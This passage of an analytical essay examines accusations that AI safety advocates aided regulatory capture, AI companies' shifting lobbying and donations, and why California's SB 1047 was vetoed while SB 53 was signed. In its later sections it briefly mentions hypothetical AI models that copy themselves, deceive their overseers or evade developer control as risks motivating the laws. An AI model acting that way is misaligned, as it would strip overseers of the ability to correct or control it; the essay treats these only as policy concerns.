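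Transformer offers climate campaigning as a counterexample. Campaigners have spent decades telling a far larger audience that civilisation is at stake, yet there have been fewer attacks on oil executives than one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. A single case is not enough to determine how much the warnings raise the risk of violence, but it does show that the risk is not zero. Advocates who take credit for what publicity achieved should count that risk among its downsides.

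### What the warnings caused

Even if advocates had published no pause letter, no article in TIME and no statement on extinction, ChatGPT would still have made AI a political subject, and alarm would have followed. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a long attack on extreme rhetoric about AI, date the turning point to February 2023, when a New York Times columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new chatbot. They also cite a British tabloid headline from January about AI driving humans extinct. The scientists behind that story had been giving evidence to a parliamentary committee, a respectable and quiet way to raise concerns.

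Some of the extreme demands came from people who weren't safety advocates, so opponents looking for hysteria in 2023 would also have found it elsewhere. The critics' list includes Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, who called for an indefinite ban on AI to protect people's economic security, and the Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan, who wanted a pause of several years.

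Without Yudkowsky's passage on air strikes, however, opponents would have lost their best quotation. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors open their list with Yudkowsky and reproduce the passage in full to illustrate where such thinking leads. Andreessen had used it a year earlier to move from disagreeing with advocates to questioning their motives. The one-sentence statement on extinction reached at least as many officials and contains nothing an opponent could use this way.

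The warnings mainly affected the language the opposition used and how quickly it formed. They gave Andreessen a reason to write in June 2023, made "doomer" useful as an insult, and may have helped to inspire an attempted murder. They did not create e/acc, which was a reply to forum posts and to a much older pessimism about technology. They also explain little of the public's distrust of AI, because most people distrust it for other reasons. As for the industry's money, Andreessen's own account suggests that he was willing to tolerate talk of doom until it seemed likely to produce laws.

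## Accusations that safety advocates were serving large AI companies

Andreessen also suspected that the largest AI companies wanted such laws. Some critics accuse safety advocates of helping with regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it should restrain. These critics usually claim that public fear of AI lets the largest companies obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. They seldom claim that the advocates take orders from the companies.

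### How a safety rule can help the largest firms

A licence or a compulsory safety test costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing, audits and lawyers cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. If the rule drove out start-ups that would have taken 1 per cent of the large company's sales, the company would spend $10 million and keep $200 million in sales.

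Open-weight developers face a further problem because they cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, or monitor what those people do with it. They publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and alter it. A licence that required recall or monitoring would amount to a ban on publishing weights, even for a rich developer.

The economist George Stigler made the classic statement of the general suspicion in 1971, writing that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to this because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without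 anyone taking a bribe.

Andreessen's June 2023 essay for a16z explains the advocates' role with a model that economists call "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that gained from bans on alcohol. Baptists supported the bans because they sincerely thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers sold illegal liquor and benefited when the law closed down their competitors. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons for laws that enriched the bootleggers, and the two groups never had to meet. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company leaders who would profit from a protected market. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Politicians presented it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks later grew much larger.

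The model explains how honest campaigners could help produce a bad law, but it doesn't show that any particular law is bad. A ban on alcohol could both save lives and enrich smugglers. Similarly, the growth of the banks after Dodd-Frank doesn't prove that the law caused it. Andreessen accepts that the arguments still have to be considered on their merits, but he also calls salaried safety researchers probable bootleggers because they are paid to worry about AI. Andreessen himself invests in AI start-ups, so by the same standard he has a motive to oppose the rules.

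### From Altman's testimony to LeCun's accusation

Sam Altman gave the critics their best evidence when he testified to the Senate on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also asked for independent audits and safety tests, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate before to plead for regulation.

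The senators and witnesses saw at once the danger that large companies could turn regulation to their advantage. When Senator Peter Welch asked what might go wrong with an agency, Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, another witness, then named the risk of regulatory capture, in which burdensome rules "keep out the little players" and achieve nothing else. But Altman had also told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the leading edge had benefits as well as dangers, since the government would have fewer to watch. A critic could easily take that as a request to protect those companies from competition.

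The accusation became a public quarrel that autumn, just before the Bletchley summit. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open source. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports Geoffrey Hinton's reply that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat.

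Hinton's answer refutes a conspiracy, but not the Baptists and bootleggers model, which assumes that people like Hinton are sincere. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this more careful version of the accusation. In a post of 29 October, reprinted by DailyAI, he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He said Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were only "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. Meta published the weights of its main models, so it had a lot to lose from such a ban.

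The accusation was taken up both on the left, which wanted stricter rules for the companies, and on the right, which wanted fewer rules for anybody. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, wrote that large companies were using a "quasi-religious ideology" about extinction to promote their products and protect their position. A writer for the Federalist Society, an association of conservative lawyers, cited LeCun's warning in arguing against the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October.

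### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

Two years later the accusation came from the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wrote in an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks quoted the essay on X on 14 October and wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" harming start-ups.

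Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and would have preferred one federal standard. He said the company had supported California's SB 53, a transparency and whistleblower law signed by Governor Newsom two weeks earlier, only because Congress was slow. He added that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. A week later, Amodei published a longer statement complaining of "inaccurate claims" and aligning himself with Vice President Vance, who had said that AI should help people with things like medicine. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owned part of Anthropic, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic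 in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks's claim about the states is weak. Anthropic had publicly backed SB 53, a major safety law in California, but legislators in dozens of other states didn't need one company's encouragement to worry about deepfakes or chatbots. The accusation of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic would have benefited if SB 53 had hurt its smaller rivals. Whether it could have hurt them depends on what the law required and which companies it covered.

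Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's colleague, extended the accusation from Anthropic to an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said wanted to "sneak in" national rules through California. In 2023 LeCun had distinguished sincere scientists from scheming companies. Krishnan treated safety groups themselves as a lobby, so even sincere advocates were now open to the accusation.

### Anthropic's political donations

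By 2026 critics could point to political donations by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, and announced another $20 million on 22 July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). Baeza Garcia reported that month that Amodei had also given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (*Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). In the New York Post, Earle cited lawmakers who regarded the campaign as a power grab disguised as safety (*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

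A company would donate to candidates who favour regulation whether it wanted to shut out its rivals or sincerely feared its own technology, so the donations don't reveal its motive. The choice of candidates is slightly more informative. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Alex Bores, who lost his congressional primary. Bores's RAISE Act binds Anthropic itself, so the company was at least willing to support a politician who had regulated it.

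Two other criticisms seem to contradict each other. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, criticizes Anthropic for opposing SB 1047 in 2024 and then endorsing the "far weaker" SB 53. If Lansing is right, the company used its influence to get lighter rules, which would do little to keep competitors out. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports that some critics think the safety campaign aims to push aside American companies that favour open models. Both could be true if Anthropic wanted rules that were easy for it to follow and hard for open-weight developers, but SB 53 does not ban publishing weights.

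Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including both Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future, and treats the total as one industry's attempt to buy influence. The donors were paying to defeat each other's candidates, so the total overstates how far they agreed. It is still reasonable to worry that a dispute between two groups of rich companies leaves little room for anyone else's opinion.

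### What the companies asked for

If the large companies were using fear to exclude rivals, we would expect them to have supported strict licensing consistently, especially when rivals began to catch up. They do not appear to have done so. Microsoft backed licensing in 2023, according to the Press Herald, but *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* describes companies lobbying against strict rules in Europe that same year.

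| Date | Proposal | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | US licences for the most capable models | OpenAI proposed them and Microsoft agreed. IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies. |
| 2023 | Rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act | Companies lobbied to narrow them. The French start-up Mistral sought an exemption. |
| July 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Anthropic opposed the bill as it then stood. |
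| May 2025 | Compulsory vetting before release | OpenAI opposed it. |
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported it. Anthropic opposed it. |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Anthropic supported it. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with it". |
| June and July 2026 | Outside testing of frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan. |
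| September 2026 | Compulsory national safety requirements | OpenAI supported them. |

Altman's changes of mind are the most informative part of this record. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. Asked whether a government institute should set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it." By then ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and a cheap Chinese open-weight model had alarmed the American industry that January. A licensing requirement would have protected OpenAI from more competition in 2025 than in 2023, yet Altman no longer wanted one.

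Altman was most likely adapting to whoever was in power. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Talk of restraint had been welcome in the Biden years, but the Trump administration favoured building. In June 2026, after the government had begun to worry about AI hacking, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal oversight by a civilian agency. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) compares this with the White House's preference for the National Security Agency. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

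OpenAI is hardly a reliable ally for safety advocates, but it does not seem to have had a steady plan to keep competitors out. When it asked for federal rules, some critics suspected it of wanting very little regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that OpenAI's blueprint covered preemption (overriding state laws) in far more detail than methods for measuring danger. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, had already reported that critics called an earlier set of OpenAI's proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

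### Small developers and open models

The American state laws mostly spare the small firms that critics say they would hurt. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Neither law would require the start-up with $20 million in the earlier example to publish a safety framework, so the large company would pay its compliance costs without eliminating a rival.

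Thresholds do not remove every risk of capture. A threshold based only on computing power covers more firms each year as chips become cheaper, although a revenue threshold corrects for that. Large companies that publish their model weights, such as Meta, are not exempted as small firms are. Legislators can also lower a threshold later. But the cost of complying with these laws falls mainly on the companies that critics accuse of wanting them.

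The proposals of summer 2026 would go further. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, like the regulator that certifies aircraft. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition for selling a model in the United States. Altman wanted an American-led international forum that could use access to markets to make countries and companies comply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that all three proposals target a small class of frontier models, but that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than companies with large legal and security teams.

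Control over market access matters because the most threatening competitors are now Chinese. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observes that American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models cut into their business. A law that made only American developers test their models would help those rivals, while one that kept uncertified models off the American market would hurt them and could be worth a great deal to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Regulators should be most careful about market access, because there the companies' safety arguments coincide with their interests.

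Even here, the companies do not act as a single bloc. Ten days after Hassabis published his plan, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open weights, along with Meta and Microsoft, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later, Amodei called for compulsory testing, tighter controls on chips and limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Signing a letter is easy, but a company trying to outlaw open models would have little reason to sign this one.

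### How companies gain influence

Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than most people who make the accusation. In their definition, capture occurs when industry influence helps produce a policy that harms the public interest. The policy may be a law that shuts out rivals, but it may also be a weak law or no law at all.

In January and February 2024 the researchers interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said developers had not yet made enough money from their products to be building barriers around them. The other said barriers to entry hardly mattered when training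 a model could cost a billion dollars.

Seventeen people are a small sample. The first of those reasons also no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The second is still persuasive. If a newcomer at the frontier needs billions for chips, spending a few million more on safety tests will rarely determine whether it can compete.

The experts described mostly undramatic channels of influence. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about and what solutions seem normal. A company might publish its own safety policy and present it as the natural model for a law, or steer a discussion into technical details that only its engineers understand. Thirteen interviews covered direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten covered influence over academics who depend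 on company money or computing power. Seven covered politicians' deference to technical experts and celebrated chief executives. The experts considered donations important at the time in only four interviews, though one expert predicted that they would become so.

Companies can use safety language in some of these methods. A chief executive who warns of extinction can seem wise as well as powerful, and may find it easier to draft the rules. But the experts more often described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China. Citing published articles, Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One would expect the reverse from a company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors.

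A larger study of news coverage supports the same conclusion. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles from around the EU's final negotiations on its AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The two most common kinds were attempts to control the story told about regulation, mainly by saying that it "stifles innovation", and evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Counting cases in the press cannot measure how much influence companies had, and reporters may overlook quieter methods. Still, if companies had mostly been using fear of AI to obtain strict rules, one would expect that fear to be at least as prominent in the coverage as the complaint about innovation.

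The accusation of capture can itself serve an industry. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses that term for the tactic of crying "capture" to stop regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation, and cite Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. Those two could still have been right about particular proposals. But the firm that warned most loudly against capture later helped fund Leading the Future, which is a more direct way for an industry to influence its regulators than anything the firm accused the advocates of doing.

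### What publicity contributed

Publicity made the accusation much easier to believe, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the statement on extinction alongside the advocates. When Ng made his accusation in October 2023, SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) mentioned that Altman had signed the statement. A list of only independent scientists would have been less useful to critics, but it would also have impressed fewer politicians.

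The same three men had not signed the letter calling for a pause, which would have stopped their companies' work. An unkind reader may conclude that they supported warnings only when doing so required no sacrifice. That is a good reason to distrust the companies, but it also shows how different their aims were from the advocates'. The pause would have hurt the leading laboratories most and given smaller rivals time to catch up.

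Altman's request for licences did not depend on the public warnings from advocates. He was speaking for a company, at a hearing that senators would probably have held anyway once ChatGPT was famous. Marcus warned about capture the same afternoon, before the statement existed. If advocates had said nothing that spring, critics could still have pointed to a powerful company asking the government to license its competitors.

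Quiet work can invite the same suspicion. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked outside AI testing organisations for their close ties to effective altruism, even though testing is the kind of technical, low-profile work that advocates of caution recommended. Crozier (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* about the people funding groups that warn of AI's harms. Both objections are to private relationships, which critics can present as scandalous discoveries because few people knew about them.

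The federal government's framework for reviewing frontier models is a clearer example. Officials kept it secret but showed it to some companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most open-source developers did not see it. Knowing the rules early gives a large company some advantage, whatever the rules contain. Campaigners from the left and right jointly asked the government to publish the framework.

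Advocates have answered the accusation best by distancing themselves from the companies. Hinton could point to the job he had given up, which was more convincing than any open letter or private briefing would have been. But Alexander's case for caution depended on advocates staying friendly with the companies. Advocates who follow that advice give up the easiest way to show their independence, even if the friendship is never reported.

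## Why California's SB 1047 was vetoed

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the most important bill that AI safety advocates had put forward, even though critics accused the advocates of serving the large AI companies. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have been the first American law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The veto is easier to study than most losses that people blame on publicity, because Newsom explained it in writing, signed many other AI bills in the same month, and signed a successor bill exactly a year later.

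### What the bill would have done

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year.

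The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

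Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to write a safety plan describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted version. The shutdown duty applied only to copies of the model that the developer controlled, so a company that published its model's weights did not have to recall them. The company still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, which worried open-source developers.

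The bill would have required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause critical harm, and would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have required a yearly independent audit of compliance from 2026, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It would have protected employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers who reported dangers to the state.

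The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

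Wiener had already softened the bill in August. He removed a proposed regulator and the threat of perjury charges, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care". Gary Marcus told KQED that the bill was "watered down" and that its value had become mainly symbolic.

### Votes, polls and the campaign

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the new version by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate grew even though the bill had become weaker, which suggests the summer's campaign against it had some effect.

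Support for the bill ranged from 28 to 78 per cent, depending on who ran the poll. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found support among Californians of about 59 per cent in July, 65 per cent in early August and 70 per cent later that month. The institute described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophes they had not taken precautions against. A national YouGov poll for one of the bill's sponsors found 78 per cent in favour, after respondents had read that AI might shut down the power grid or help somebody make biological weapons.

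A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. Its question mentioned "orders from state bureaucrats" and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups. That was misleading, because a small start-up could not afford to train a covered model. The sponsors' wording was closer to the bill but left out what it might cost. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so the polls mainly measured how people react to a description. They show that people liked the idea of compulsory safety tests, but they do not show that many voters would punish a governor for vetoing the bill.

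Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it alongside its author: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures. Wiener called it a light-touch bill that was needed because Congress had not acted. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, compared it to requiring drug companies to run clinical trials before selling a drug. Anthropic had proposed substantial amendments to an earlier version, and after Wiener changed the bill, Dario Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

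OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups representing Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, according to MPR News (2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also wanted federal rules, so that companies would not face different laws in each state, and that Representative Nancy Pelosi asked Newsom to veto the bill to protect innovation. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, feared it would hurt the city's economy. Yann LeCun thought it would kill open-source AI. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig disagreed, arguing that developers would prefer open models that were less likely to cause harm and expose them to liability.

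### Newsom's message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made six main points:

1. California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he takes the responsibility to regulate them seriously. He had other bills before him that dealt with current risks, such as deepfakes and threats to privacy.
2. A law that covers only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models may turn out to be just as dangerous.
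3. The bill ignores how people use a system. It does not ask whether the system makes critical decisions, handles sensitive data or operates somewhere risky, so it applies strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.
4. The technology is young and changing fast, so regulation has to be adaptable and based on evidence about what AI systems can do.
5. The danger is real. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and said safety protocols must be adopted.
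6. California may need to act alone if Congress does not.

The complaints about size support different changes to the law. It should cover more small models if these can be dangerous, but cover fewer large models, or require less of their developers, if large models often do harmless things. Newsom's call for adaptability is also odd, since the bill required a state agency to revise the computing thresholds every year. But he was right that the developer of a large and harmless model would have had to pay for tests and audits.

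### Did he object to regulating by size?

If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it selected models by size, we would expect him to have signed bills that regulated particular uses of AI, and to have wanted a successor that did not select models by size.

Newsom did sign bills about particular uses of AI. The legislature sent him 38 AI bills that session, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) says he signed 17 in the 30 days before the veto, although it lists 18. Most of them address a specific harm or setting, such as sexual deepfakes, copies of dead performers, or insurers' use of AI to decide whether a treatment is necessary. But one of them, on deceptive election content, applies only to online platforms with at least a million Californian users, so he did not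 object to every threshold based on size. A platform's audience is more closely connected to the harm of a false election video than computing power is to the harm a model might do.

The prediction about the successor failed. SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue threshold is another measure of size. Newsom could reply that SB 53 requires much less, so covering the wrong models matters less. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year. But only the legislature can act on those recommendations, so SB 53 is harder to adapt than the bill he vetoed. His objection may have been sincere, but it cannot have been his main reason for the veto unless he changed his mind within a year.

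### Did companies and politicians press him into it?

Plenty of evidence suggests that Newsom was pressured to veto the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom. Ron Conway, an investor close to both Newsom and Pelosi who later helped fund Leading the Future, reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill. Transformer adds that Google was a major donor to three of the Californian Democrats in Congress who opposed it, and that Newsom, who hoped to run for president, could not risk alienating such people. Eight of the state's congressional Democrats asked for a veto in an open letter, according to an opinion piece in The Guardian. Zoe Lofgren, an opponent of the bill and the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees technology, also lobbied state legislators personally. SiliconANGLE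 (2024) called the veto unsurprising.

Some supporters of the bill also attributed Pelosi's opposition to personal motives. Astral Codex Ten repeats theories that she wanted to protect her investments in AI, or to deny a victory to Wiener, who might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. It calls the second theory even more conspiratorial than the first. Neither is needed to explain why a politician from San Francisco would side with the technology industry.

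If pressure was decisive, Newsom should have signed bills that put little burden on the leading developers, and SB 1047's successor should have been a bill they could tolerate. Both predictions mostly came true. None of the bills he signed that month exposed a company to a fine of a tenth of its training costs or stopped it from releasing a model. The most demanding for developers was probably one that required them to publish information about their training data.

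SB 53 fits the pattern too. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener tailored it to win Newsom's support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

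But Newsom did not need the industry's consent. The same analysis lists two business groups that still opposed SB 53 and three that opposed it unless amended, although some may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. KQED also reports that both sides lobbied his office heavily in 2024, so he was under pressure to sign SB 1047 as well.

Newsom may simply have agreed with the companies. The labour leader Lorena Gonzalez told the Los Angeles Times that his favourite word was "innovation" (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024). Newsom explained his views on technology at a conference, in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce and godfather of Newsom's oldest child. A governor who yields to such friends would probably sign and veto the same bills as one who shares their opinions. The difference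 hardly matters for judging the early caution about publicity, because in either case the problem was what the bill would cost the companies.

### Did the fear of extinction sink it?

SB 1047 was clearly connected to the warnings of 2023, since the Center for AI Safety had published the statement on extinction and its political arm sponsored the bill. If that connection was the deciding reason for the veto, there is a strong case for the early caution about publicity. We would then expect Newsom to have avoided other measures about catastrophe, and any later bill that succeeded to have had different sponsors and said less about the most extreme dangers.

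One of these predictions came true. The Center for AI Safety's political arm did not sponsor SB 53, and another safety group, the Secure AI Project, joined the two remaining sponsors instead. Newsom's veto message also lends some support to this explanation. He praised the other bills for dealing with "specific, known risks" and wrote of protecting people from "actual threats", as if the dangers in SB 1047 were less real. Critics of extinction warnings draw the same contrast.

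The rest of the evidence is against it. On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the state to assess how AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that cause mass casualties. In his veto message, he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. The message may have been too tactful to show his real opinion, but SB 53 is stronger evidence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists "loss of control" among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and its legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. SB 1047's findings had focused on weapons and cyberattacks and mentioned human control only in passing.

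Legislators had also read about extinction. The committee's analysis of SB 53 cites the 2023 statement, quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, and compares AI to the sorcerer's apprentice, who lost control of an enchanted broom. An earlier version of the bill had passed the committee 10–0 and the Senate 37–0. SB 53 had an easier time than SB 1047, although it contained more about loss of control, and it required less of companies.

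Fear of extinction may still have hurt the bill indirectly, for example by making members of Congress more willing to oppose a state bill. But Newsom accepted regulation on the same subject, and even the size threshold, once the duties were light enough. The burden on companies therefore explains the veto better than his stated objection or the bill's association with doom.

### The expert report and SB 53

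When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead work on a better approach. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and the opinion piece in The Guardian criticized her for doing so without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her start-up. So supporters of the bill had some reason to expect a report that recommended doing nothing.

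The final report, published in June 2025, was more favourable to regulation. According to passages quoted in the committee's analysis, it recommended that developers disclose their models' risks and how they address them. The experts also wanted companies to report harmful incidents. They warned that capable systems might deceive the people overseeing them, so rules should also cover models that companies use internally. They compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which had known more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. The experts thought thresholds should not rely on a single measure, and that governments should be able to change both the measure and the number.

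Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The two bills differ mainly in what they make a developer do once it has found a danger:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
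| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care | Developer describes its own approach, publishes it and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
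| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for handling critical safety risks |

The two bills also define incidents differently, which the table does not show. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Under SB 53, if thieves copied a dangerous model but had not yet used it, the developer would not have to tell the state.

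The penalties are harder to compare. For a model whose computing power cost $1 billion, a first fine could have reached $100 million under SB 1047, a hundred times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. But SB 1047 reserved those fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows a fine when a large developer breaks its own safety plan, even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

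### What the veto cost

The veto delayed regulation by about a year. New Californian laws usually take effect on 1 January, so SB 1047 would have applied from the start of 2025, while SB 53 applied from the start of 2026. The practical delay was shorter for some duties, because SB 1047's largest penalties covered only harm or threats from 2026 onwards.

The larger loss was in substance. Under SB 53, California can punish a company for failing to describe its precautions or follow them, but not for having precautions that are too weak. How much that matters depends on how good the companies' own plans are. According to the text of SB 53, the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made existing promises binding.

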